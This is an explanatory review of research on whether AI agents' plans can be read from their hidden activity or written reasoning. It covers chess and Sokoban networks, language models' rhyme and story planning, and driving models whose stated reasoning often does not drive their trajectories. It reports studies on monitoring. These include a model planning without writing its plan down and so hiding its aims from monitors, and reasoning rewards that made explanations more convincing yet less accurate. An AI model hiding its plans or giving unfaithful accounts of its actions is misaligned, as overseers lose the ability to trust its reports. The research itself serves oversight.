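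The basic mechanism seems to recur across training runs. The researchers trained four more copies of DRC from different random starting points and labelled their channels with an imperfect program. It found 28 to 36 channels for planning and choosing moves in each copy, compared with 38 in the original. All four had plan extension kernels, and most showed clear suppression between competing directions. But these copies share one design and play one game, so they provide little evidence about other agents.

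### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a tree search like MuZero's. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, with the search switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and one token for each of the 64 squares. It still plays well enough without search for a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

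They started with 900,000 chess puzzles that have one winning first move. They removed the puzzles that a weaker network could solve, which probably don't require much looking ahead, and the ones that Leela got wrong, leaving about 22,500. The interesting move in each puzzle is the third, Leela's next move after the opponent's reply.

To find where Leela stores information about this move, the researchers altered each board slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied hidden activity from the altered board into a run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the change in the log odds of the correct first move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela gives that move. In the tenth layer, replacing the activity at the square where the *third* move ends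 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing it at the most influential of the squares with no special role reduced them by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

They also found a single attention weight, in one part of the twelfth layer, that carries this information from the square where the third move ends back to the square where the first move ends. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights in that part to zero had a much smaller effect.

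In 92% of puzzles, a probe that started from the square where the first move ends correctly identified where the third move would end. The same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network was right in only 15%. Probing the untrained copy is a better control than probing the raw board because the untrained copy also mixes information from different squares.

Jenner and colleagues chose positions where looking ahead should matter and where Leela finds the answer, so the 92% doesn't apply to ordinary games. They also followed only one line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it processes several lines of play. How far ahead it looks varies greatly with the position.

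### A correct plan that the network doesn't follow

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They read out the network's preferred move after each layer by skipping what the later layers would add. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first after a middle layer but not after the last one. They call these *forgotten puzzles* and collected 8,648 of them, using nearly the same criteria as for their 23,601 solved puzzles.

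The network still showed signs of look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. Probes identified the third move of the winning line in up to 79% of them, compared with 90% of solved puzzles. Zeroing the single attention weight that Jenner and colleagues had found still made the correct move less likely. So the plan could be read and had some influence on the output, but the network chose a different move, and an observer who trusted the plan would have predicted the wrong one.

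The probe also has to start from the square where the first move ends. The network's output gives this square in a solved puzzle but points somewhere else in a forgotten one, so an observer who doesn't already know the solution wouldn't know where to start.

Sandmann and colleagues think the late layers override the plan because the network has learned a preference for safe play. The correct move in these puzzles is usually forcing and often part of a sacrifice, and the network tends to replace it with a quiet one. When the researchers shifted the hidden activity so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

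This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. With the same shift, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles it had not solved at any layer, where there was no correct answer to override. Puzzles often reward bold moves, so some of the improvement may come from bolder play. But the central finding, that the network can represent the right line and play something else, doesn't depend on why this happens.

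### Agents without a board in their memory

DRC's memory has a place for every square of the board, and Leela has a token for every square, so researchers know where to look. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) divides Bush and colleagues' findings into eight claims. Two of them, about DRC's type of memory and about probes that read one small area, make little sense without a grid.

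Bush and colleagues did find similar plans in other Sokoban agents. One is a version of DRC with nine layers and a single tick per move. Another has no memory and, like IMPALA, turns the board into a move in a single pass, but its 24 processing blocks keep the shape of the board throughout. In this agent, the boxes' routes become clearest around the tenth block and the figure's path around the sixteenth, so the network may work out the pushes before the walking.

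These agents also show that the best place to read a plan may not be the best place to change it. In the nine-layer DRC, probes for the boxes' routes were slightly more accurate in the eighth layer than in the sixth, but interventions worked much better in the sixth. In the agent without a memory, interventions worked very well in the first block, although probes were more accurate later in the network.

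The results were weaker when the researchers kept DRC but changed the game to Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Probes found little trace of the label that had worked so well in Sokoban, which side the agent will enter a square from. After some experimentation, the researchers found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit within the next 16 moves. Pictures of these predictions show connected paths that often lead to a pill or an edible ghost, so the plan may end at the next such target instead of after a fixed number of moves. Trying more concepts makes it more likely that one will fit by chance, and the researchers report no interventions in this game that would rule this out.

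*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studies agents with a memory but no world model in ForageWorld, a survival game with predators, dwindling food and a limited view. It combines statistical analysis of the agents' paths with decoding of their memory, and finds behaviour that resembles planning. Researchers had roughly this much evidence about DRC before anyone altered its plan.

If a simulated robot's network receives joint angles, it may have no activity that corresponds to individual squares for a probe to read. Bush and colleagues suggest training probes on all the activity in a layer in such cases, and using nonlinear probes if the information isn't stored in a simple form. Both changes make it easier for the probe to work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Researchers would also have to guess what the plan is made of. Even in Sokoban, where the board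 suggested the answer, it was reasonable to guess that the plan was made of future moves, but probes for those moves found almost nothing.

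## Do language models hold plans that can be read before they act?

Arghal and colleagues recovered part of a list of upcoming moves from GPT-OSS-20B, the language model whose hidden maps of text mazes they had decoded, although such a list was the wrong thing to look for in the Sokoban player. At each step through a maze, GPT-OSS-20B receives the current grid as text, writes some reasoning and names a direction. Because it reasons afresh before each move, it isn't obvious that anything before the first move would reveal the later ones.

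### Ten moves at once

For each of 3,000 runs, the researchers recorded the hidden activity at three tokens, either just before the model started its reasoning or just before it gave its first answer. They then trained a plan decoder, a small transformer that predicts the next ten moves from these three lists of numbers. Each move has its own learned query, which attends to the same three lists and produces a probability for every direction.

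A decoder that predicted one move after another would be harder to interpret. Suppose the hidden activity reveals only that the first move is to the right. Because routes often run straight, the decoder could continue from its first answer with "right, right, right" and get several moves correct that the model had not yet settled. Predicting all the steps at once reduces this problem, because the decoder can't build on its earlier answers. But the query for the fifth move can still read the first move from the hidden activity and predict that the route continues straight.

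The decoder is scored on prefix accuracy, the share of runs in which its first N predicted moves all match the agent's. Random guessing would score 0.25^N, which is 25% for one move and 0.1% for five. The decoder got the first move right in 66.5% of runs when it used activity from after the reasoning, and in 41.5% when it used activity from before. For five moves, the earlier activity gave better predictions, at 7.3%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the hidden activity from the longer route towards the next step. The decoded maps also became less accurate, with about 75% of cells correct before the reasoning and 60% after it.

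Random guessing is a weak baseline for both results. By the end of its reasoning, the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, so the move must be somewhere in its hidden activity, yet the decoder missed it in a third of the runs. The five-move result is also less impressive because the average path was only about five steps long. If the goal is three cells to the right and two cells up on an open grid, there are ten shortest routes, so a forecaster who knew only the two positions could pick one at random and be right 10% of the time. Rough positions can be read from the same hidden activity, so the decoder may have worked out a likely route itself.

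To check whether the decoder was solving the maze by itself, the researchers compared versions with one, two and four layers. If it was, larger versions should do better, but the two-layer version did best overall. This is some evidence that the decoder wasn't solving the maze itself, though the four-layer version may have had too few examples to learn from.

The decoded maps seem to explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze decoded from the model, so the agent may have acted sensibly on an inaccurate map. But a map that puts the goal slightly in the wrong place will also make many wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, the real maze matched the agent's behaviour better, with about 87% of its moves optimal there, compared with 82.5% on the decoded maps.

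None of this shows that the decoded plan affects what the agent does, because nobody has yet edited the plan's ten moves. The single-layer swaps of hidden activity described earlier targeted the positions of the agent and goal, and they left the agent's move unchanged in all 456 runs.

### Good rankings, bad choices

An observer might do better to look for the agent's evaluation of each option rather than its route. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tried this with GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, an older open model. Their first test is a five-by-five grid where the agent sees only the four cells next to it, but the prompt includes a record of everything it has seen so far. The second is WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits an instruction. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 based on how well the purchase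 matches.

In the grid, the value of a move is minus the number of steps from the new cell to the goal, counting unseen cells as free. WebShop has no such formula, so the researchers estimated values by taking two or three products the model might click, letting the model continue 40 times after each click, and averaging the rewards. Linear probes then learned to rank the options from hidden activity recorded before the model began its answer.

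The table gives the share of decisions in which only one of the two, the probe or the model, picked the best option.

| Model | Grid: only the probe right | Grid: only the model right | WebShop: only the probe right | WebShop: only the model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

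In WebShop, the probes identified the better product in more than 80% of cases, but the models picked it only about half the time. So although the probes are good at finding the best option, they are poor at forecasting what the agent will choose. An observer who expected Qwen2.5-7B to make the probe's top-ranked move in the grid would be right at most 40% of the time.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent the values of their options but don't reliably use them. Similarly, on the chess network Leela's "forgotten" puzzles, a middle layer favours the winning move and the last layer doesn't. But researchers read Leela's favoured move through the network's own output stage, whereas Luo and colleagues' probes learned from the right answers. A probe trained on the results of thousands of purchases could combine clues in the hidden activity, such as a matching colour or size, into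 a better ranking than the model ever computes.

The baselines only partly address this. In the grid, the probe beat a rule that ignores walls and picks the move closest to the goal. It did so even where a known wall forced a detour, so it had not just learned that rule. A stricter test would train the same probe on the list of known cells, much as Bush and colleagues trained probes on the Sokoban board.

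### Two ways to push a decision

Luo and colleagues then edited the hidden activity to try to make the models prefer the option that the probe ranked higher. One method was to push the activity along the probe's direction, which increases the difference in value that the probe reads. This had small and inconsistent effects on the models' choices, perhaps because later layers make little use of the pattern that the probe reads.

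Their second method, which they call Natural Value Transport, starts from changes that the model itself goes through. The researchers took pairs of grid prompts that were identical except that one cell was blocked in one and free in the other. For each pair they recorded the change in hidden activity, Δh, and the change in the decoded values, Δv. They then looked for the matrix B that best predicts the first from the second:

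B = argmin Σᵢ ‖Δhᵢ − B·Δvᵢ‖² + λ‖B‖²

The last term keeps B small. To promote a move, the program sets a target change in values, δv, and adds B·δv to the hidden activity. In WebShop, the differences come from pairs of products on the same page.

These edits shifted the models' preferences more consistently, especially in later layers. Edits of the same size in random directions did not reproduce the pattern. The edits also steered whole runs, with the probe choosing which option to promote. In 100 new grids, Qwen2.5-7B's successes rose from 14 to 30, GPT-OSS-20B's from 58 to 64, and Qwen2.5-32B's from 59 to 68. On WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452, and the other two models improved by about 0.03 and 0.04.

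This is good evidence that the edits change decisions, but it doesn't show that the values alone are responsible. When a cell changes from free to blocked, the model's record of the wall also changes, and the edit may include some of that change. In the grid, the program also replaced any move into a known wall with the probe's best valid move, which may account for part of the improvement.

### When is a decoded future a plan?

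Language models mostly write text, so their next action is usually the next word. Several researchers have predicted later words, or properties of the whole answer, from a model's hidden activity. Some, including Dong and colleagues (2025), take this as evidence that the model plans its answer. Safety researchers are particularly interested in this question because a model that can plan without writing its plan down could hide its aims from people who monitor its text.

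In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that such predictions are not enough to show that a model plans. Suppose a model has learned to write 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the number five places ahead, because the current number determines it. But the model needs no plan, since it only has to add two each time.

Under one proposed causal definition, a model engages in *latent planning* if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that affects its output in two ways. The representation must cause the model to produce that word at some point after the next token (forward planning) and to write something beforehand that prepares for the word (backward planning).

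The second condition excludes many cases that look like planning. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and erasing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would be forward planning. But the model could write the next word, "is", without representing which city comes after it.

To show the difference, Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of Dong and colleagues' experiments. The prompt gives the first sentence of a story and asks for a second one that introduces a new animal. For Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study, a probe at the last token of the prompt predicted the animal with an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced all the hidden activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the new animal appeared in less than 10% of cases,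 and the original animal usually stayed. The models must have drawn most of the information for choosing the animal from elsewhere, perhaps from the story's first sentence, which the swap left unchanged.

They also point out that the text before the animal is rarely specific to it. One story introduces "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious.

The backward condition may be too strict for an observer who mainly wants to predict what the agent will do. A model might choose the culprit at the start of a detective story and then write several neutral pages before naming him. If its representation of the culprit caused the ending, reading it early would be very useful, even though the pages in between would fail the backward test. A probe can also forecast the counting model's output well, but this is less useful because anyone who has read the last two numbers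 can do the same.

### "An accountant"

The choice between "a" and "an" provides a small, clean test of both conditions. To write "an" in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", a model must have "accountant" available one word early, or at least a word that begins with a vowel. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* uses "An astronomer" as an informal example of how training a model to predict the next word well rewards it for working out the word after that.

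Hanna and Ameisen tested this on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used *transcoders*, extra networks that rewrite part of a model's hidden activity as a long list of *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each responds to a single concept, so researchers can label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, an "accountant" feature is active before the model writes "an". It strengthens features that promote words like "accountant", which strengthen features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero lowered the probability of a correct "an". In examples the model had got wrong, multiplying the planning features by five sharply raised the probability of "an", while multiplying randomly chosen features had no such effect.

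Almost nothing happened in either test when the right article was "a". The models write "a" by default, and the smallest ones never write anything else, so a plan matters only when it has to override that default. Someone who tested the features only on common cases would have concluded that they do nothing.

The features might favour "an" directly, simply because "accountant" and "an" have similar representations. The researchers tested this by boosting the planning features while holding all the other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through the features for "an". Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen address this with a second task, in which the model has to write "there is 1" or "there are 2" after some animals have left. The smaller models usually worked out the right number but wrote phrases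 like "there are 1 dog", because they didn't use the result early enough to choose the verb.

In a third task, choosing between "el" and "la" in Spanish, the models had few planning features, and changing them had little effect. The models' planning seems to be a collection of separate skills, each learned where training rewarded it, rather than a general ability.

### Rhymes

A rhyming couplet can show whether a model plans more than one word ahead, because the model has to end the second line on a suitable word about eight tokens later. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku and published the results in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had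 written any of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. They then injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems. The line ended in the injected word 70% of the time, usually with a new sentence built around it. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model wrote about a meadow's "verdant green" instead of a peaceful night. This broke the rhyme, so the injected plan had overridden the rhyme scheme. In the carrot couplet, steering towards "green" worked only at the line break token.

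This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions over a whole line. However, two candidate words were active in the carrot poem, so a reader of the plan would have had to guess between them. Lindsey and colleagues also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed them in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same mechanism in Qwen3 and mostly didn't find it. The larger models rhymed more than half the time, but they began the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching end caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match. Replacing the sound features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases for the larger models, which satisfies the forward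 condition. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but these changes didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. With the new sound still injected, the models completed the rhyme about equally often after the changed words and after the original ones.

The larger models showed signs of shorter plans. Some features promote a single word, such as "night", and become active a few words before it. Steering with these features sometimes produced a whole phrase like "in the night".

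In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from three families with simpler tools. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word, then swapped hidden activity between pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". If the second line then rhymed with the other word, the swapped activity contained the rhyme and the model used it. The table shows the share of second lines that rhymed with the other word after a swap in all layers at once, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break.

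| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information stored at the line break, and none of the other 13 models scored above 7% there. But probes could also read the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, clearly better than at the first word of the new line. An observer with only a probe would have concluded that all three models plan at the line break.

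Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that move information between tokens. At around layer 30, these heads copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Changing only what they copied produced the new rhyme in 57% of cases, while replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer produced it in 63%. These percentages are rough because the swaps used only five pairs of first lines, but a separate steering experiment with ten rhyme schemes showed the same difference between the models.

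The results for Qwen3 are consistent. In both studies, researchers could change the rhyme at the end of the first line. In Hanna and Ameisen's circuit, the model retrieves the rhyme from earlier in the text when it is needed, which explains why the line break didn't matter. Calling this a plan seems generous, because although the rhyme sound at the word "stayed" predicts the end of the next line, a person who knows that the text is a couplet can make the same prediction from the word itself.

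It is less clear that Gemma-3-27B plans in the full sense, because Ma and Rui tested only the forward condition. They measured which sound the line ended on, not whether the words before it prepared for the ending. Size alone can't explain why this model differs from the others, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large. Within the Qwen3 family, however, Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning grow with size. The models that now work as agents are far more capable than any in these experiments and may plan further ahead, but few open tools exist for tracing features in large models.

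### The next event in a story

A story is longer than a couplet and has no fixed word at the end to look for, so Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, looked for types of event. They had four open models, each with 24 to 32 billion parameters, write 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model marked the main events, about twelve per story, and labelled each by whether it changes a character's mind, a relationship between characters, or the world around them. An event can have more than one label.

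At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of the events that followed. In all four models, the probes did better than a constant guess for at least four events ahead. Jung and colleagues compared them with predictors given only the story so far, converted into numbers by a separate text model. For the next event, the probe on OLMo-3.1-32B's hidden activity had an average precision of 0.70, where 1 means that the probe ranked every event with a label above every event without it. The better of the two main text predictors scored 0.61 and the constant guess 0.47. For events further ahead, the probes did not reliably beat the text predictors in any of the models.

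Few of the other experiments on language models include a comparison like this, though it is the one that matters most to an observer. Any reader can see that two characters who have just quarrelled are likely to reconcile or break with each other at some point. The next event was the only case in which the probe revealed something the text predictors had missed, and a better text predictor might have found it too.

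The comparison also doesn't settle whether the models plan. Jung and colleagues cite Wu, Morris and Levine's (2024) distinction between *pre-caching*, in which a model computes something now because it will need it later, and *breadcrumbs*, in which information useful for the current word also happens to be useful later. A record of the quarrel would help the model write its next sentence, and a probe could use the same record to predict the next event.

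The researchers also steered two of the models along the direction their probe used for relationship events. In OLMo, pushing one way throughout the story raised the share of these events by 17 percentage points, and pushing the other way lowered it by 24. In Gemma-4-31B, which had the most accurate probes, strong pushes in either direction lowered the share, and the text often broke down. As with the values in WebShop, an accurate probe didn't guarantee that steering along its direction would work. The OLMo result also doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction, because the push was applied at every token and may have changed the story just by favouring certain words.

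### Options the model did not take

A supervisor may also want to know what else the model considered. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows how easily a probe can give a false answer to this question. It also points out that hidden activity can contain information about a possible future even if the model didn't work that future out before choosing.

Suppose a model can go through door A or door B, and a probe trained on its hidden activity correctly identifies the door the model rejected. The probe may have detected only the chosen door and picked the other by elimination. Sion encountered this problem in an experiment with simple symbolic worlds. The first probe failed. It identified the unchosen route correctly in both worlds of a pair for 2.0% of pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline given the text and the model's choice. In a follow-up, Sion found that identifying the chosen option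 could be enough to work out the unchosen one, so even a success would have been hard to interpret.

The repaired version has a chosen option, A, and two unchosen options, B and C, only one of which leads any further. Worlds are paired so that B leads further in one and C in the other, while the choice and the final descriptions of B and C are the same in both. A decoder that used only these fixed parts would give the same answer in both worlds, so on average it could be right at most half the time. A clearly higher score would show that the hidden activity depends on the route not taken. The probe scored 52.1%, which is within the range of chance.

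Sion doesn't conclude that the model ignored the other routes, because the probe may have been too weak or applied in the wrong place. Sion also cites some evidence against that conclusion from Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), who found that, in several tasks, language models' hidden activity keeps information about correct continuations that the models never write. It is still unknown whether the models compare these continuations before choosing one.

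## Do driving models and robots act on the plans they write?

Some driving systems and robots write their plan in ordinary language before they move, so anyone can read it without a potentially misleading probe of the network's hidden activity. Most of these are *vision-language-action models*, networks that take in camera images and words and output movements. A car with such a model might write "slow down, a pedestrian is about to cross" and then brake. The model may have produced the sentence and the braking separately, in which case the car didn't brake because of the sentence.

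### From a sentence to a trajectory

*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes one such driving model. The model receives images from two front cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. A large network turns these into tokens and writes its stated reasoning one token at a time. A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the trajectory by starting from random numbers and refining them in a few steps into 64 pairs of values. Each pair gives the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path for a tenth of a second. A formula for vehicle motion converts the pairs into a path for roughly the next six seconds. In NVIDIA's timing test, the whole cycle took 99 milliseconds, including 70 milliseconds to write 40 tokens of reasoning.

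The action expert can read the large network's hidden activity for the text, the images and the motion history. If the car is already braking and the camera shows a red light, the expert can produce a braking trajectory from these alone, whether or not the text includes "stop for the red light". As with Xie and colleagues' robot arm and its waypoints, imitation training doesn't prevent this, because a model can learn to match both the example texts and the recorded trajectories without using the text to produce the trajectory.

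There are two simple ways in which the scene, the text and the action could be connected:

scene → text → action

text ← scene → action

In the chain, the scene affects the action only through the text, while in the parallel structure the scene produces both and the text has no effect on the action. At a red light, a model with either structure writes "stop" and stops, so telling them apart requires changing the text and checking whether the action changes.

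Real models can also lie somewhere in between. If o is the observation, z the text and a the action, the general form is

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

and the last term may depend on z strongly, weakly or not at all. A mixture is probably the best design for driving. A sentence can settle whether to overtake a parked van, but only the images show exactly where the van is.

### Driving just as well without the text

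In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built a data set called DriveMind to find out which of these structures driving models learn. It contains about 50,000 moments from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded human driving. For each moment, the model receives the car's current state, its recent positions and its navigation goal in words, but it has to work out the lanes, traffic lights and other road users from the images.

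GPT-4.1 wrote the example reasoning, which consists of a scene description, an analysis of causes and an overall decision. Song and colleagues gave it the correct details of the scene and the path the human driver then took, so these texts are explanations written after the event. Reviewers checked about 5,000 of them and rejected only two.

The researchers then trained several copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, and withheld something different from each. They tested each copy on 14 types of scene, with 200 scenes of each type. The open-loop score depends on how closely the planned path matches the human driver's. For the closed-loop score, the model drives a simulated car among recorded traffic. Both scores are out of 100, and the table gives them for a three-second horizon.

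| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, and wrote text | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Everything, but wrote no text | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No images, and wrote no text | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| No recent positions, but wrote text | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Images only, and wrote text | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Leaving out the text made no real difference, and neither did leaving out both the text and the images. With neither, the model did well just by extrapolating from the car's speed and recent positions. Copies of another open model, LLaVA-1.6, gave the same result.

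These results reflect the test as much as the models. If a model can score almost 93 without seeing the road, reasoning about the road can add little to its score. The large drop without the given information is unsurprising, because a grid of camera images hardly shows how fast the car is moving. Because Song and colleagues trained each copy separately, the copies that wrote no text could learn other ways to choose a path. Their scores show that the text is unnecessary on this test, but a model that does write text might still use it.

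The researchers therefore edited the output of the model that writes text, replacing its overall decision with an incompatible one from a different situation. They left the images unchanged and let the model continue with the trajectory. Contradicting the decision barely changed the two scores, which fell from 92.56 to 92.39 and from 92.38 to 92.17. The model may still have drawn on the scene description and the analysis, which were left in place, but an observer would rely most on the decision.

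Another test mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent positions in the input, so that a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. The planned manoeuvre switched sides too. The researchers inspected the outputs of one model, and in every case the text contradicted the trajectory. For example, the text still contained a correct argument for a left turn while the trajectory turned right.

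They also added a small false sideways speed to the given information, equal to a fraction δ of the car's true speed v. If a model simply followed the false number for T seconds, the end of its path would move by δ·v·T, so they measured

(actual shift of the endpoint) / (δ · v · T)

At 10 metres per second, with δ = 0.1 and T = 3, the denominator is 3 metres. The average ratio at this δ was 2.17, so the model overreacted to the false speed instead of correcting it from the images. GPT-4o, which had no special training for driving, had a ratio of 1.35. This test shows how much the models depend on the given numbers, but it gives little evidence of whether they also use their text.

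Song and colleagues propose the *reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis*, which says that current training leads driving models to plan from the given information and produce their reasoning as a by-product. They base it on these results and on attention weights that are consistent with them. Further training that rewarded accurate paths didn't improve the scores of the model that writes text. The swapped decisions and the mirrored positions support the hypothesis well for these models, while the comparison between separately trained copies adds less support.

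### Five explanations for one green light

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested ten driving models and three general vision-language models on recorded street scenes. They sorted what is visible in each scene by its effect on the car. A green light lets the car proceed, a pedestrian beside the crossing would matter only if they stepped out, and a van parked out of the way doesn't matter. From this they made 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. For 1,000 of the altered situations, they constructed a path that the car should take.

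The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. A model's accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to its trajectory error (correlation −0.1). UniDrive-VLA had the smallest error, 0.68 metres on average, but came seventh on the questions. The correlation comes from 13 models of very different designs, so it is weak evidence about whether any one of them uses its own reasoning.

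When the prompt described a changed scene, Orion's trajectory stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases and RecogDrive's in 89.0%. WiseAD responded best, with a suitable change in 48.7% of cases, compared with 20.1% for the next best model.

To see where the information gets lost, Chembu and colleagues took one scene in which the car accelerates straight through a green light and replaced the model's own reasoning with each of five other texts. One describes a pedestrian approaching the crossing, and another says the light has turned red and the car must brake at once. The other three call for accelerating, turning left and turning right. If the text steers the car, the five trajectories should differ. They repeated the test with the images, the motion history or both hidden from the model. The table shows how much the choice of text affected the trajectories of two driving models.

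| What the model could still use | OpenREAD | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Images and motion history | No effect | No effect |
| Images only | No effect | No effect |
| Motion history only | Some effect | No effect |
| Neither | Clear effect | No effect |

Alpamayo-1.5, a later model from the same family as Alpamayo-R1, behaved as the parallel structure predicts. OpenREAD followed its text only when it had no images, but a car on the road has its cameras on. The choice of text had no effect on two general models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and Cosmos-Reason2-8B, when they had images, and without images their trajectories broke down.

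Removing the text altogether had a different effect from replacing it. With images and motion history available, Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed the same, OpenREAD's shifted somewhat, and the two general models' paths broke down. So the presence of text mattered for three of the four models, although its content made no difference. Similarly, Valmeekam and colleagues' maze solvers still benefited from learning to write searches from unrelated mazes.

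Chembu and colleagues conclude that current driving models produce their reasoning in parallel with the trajectory. Evidence from one scene and four models can't support such a general claim, though Song and colleagues' swap of decisions gives it some support.

It is also unclear whether a car should obey inserted text. A model would be dangerous if it braked hard in traffic because of a sentence about a red light while its camera showed a green one. A fairer test would use scenes where either choice is reasonable, such as passing a parked van now or waiting, and change only the choice in the text. If the car still ignored the text, that would be stronger evidence that an observer shouldn't treat the text as a plan.

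### Rewarding text that matches the driving

*Alpamayo-R1* tries to tie the text to the driving in two ways. The first is to restrict the example texts, which cover 700,000 video segments. Each text contains at most one decision about speed and one about steering, chosen from a fixed list that includes yielding and changing lanes. It may cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision.

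Training on these texts improved the driving. In difficult scenes, the best of six predicted trajectories was on average 0.868 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.994 metres for a version trained to output only trajectories. In 75 demanding simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of runs instead of 17%. Song and colleagues found no benefit, perhaps because a blind model could handle many of the scenes in their test.

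The second measure was reinforcement learning with a reward for consistency. A program translates the trajectory into simple manoeuvres, such as slowing gently or steering left, and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. The reward is 1 if the two agree on both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. A second reward is for the quality of the reasoning, which a large reasoning model grades from 0 to 5, and a third is for safe, smooth driving. The table shows the results for a small version with half a billion parameters.

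| Training | Trajectory error | Reasoning grade | Text matches driving | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for reasoning quality | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

When training rewarded only the quality of the model's reasoning, the grade for its reasoning rose sharply, but the text matched the driving less often. An observer would have found the explanations more convincing even though they were less accurate.

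The consistency reward fixed this, but a model can reach 85% agreement either by adjusting its driving to the text or by learning to write text that describes what it would have done anyway. The trajectory error fell, so the driving did change, but this doesn't show that the text caused the change. Chembu and colleagues report that Alpamayo-1.5's training included this kind of consistency reward, yet none of the five texts inserted in the green-light test affected its path.

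Chembu and colleagues also suspect that the reward for agreeing with typical trajectories may discourage correct reasoning about unusual situations. Alpamayo-1.5 answered only 36.9% of their questions correctly, while Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model they compare it with, answered 70.6%. OpenREAD's training rewarded good answers regardless of its trajectory, and it scored only 2.3 percentage points lower than the model it was built on. These models differ in many other ways, so this explanation is still a guess.

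### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from *functional* reasoning, which improves what the agent does. The texts that helped Alpamayo-R1 in difficult scenes were functional, but not necessarily faithful.

Foutter and colleagues tested whether a model's text and driving improve together by comparing an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene, and the researchers compared the versions' trajectory errors. Reinforcement learning reduced trajectory error most reliably when it also improved the text, but it often reduced the error when the text stayed the same or got worse. The groups in this comparison are small, and Foutter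 and colleagues call the link inconclusive.

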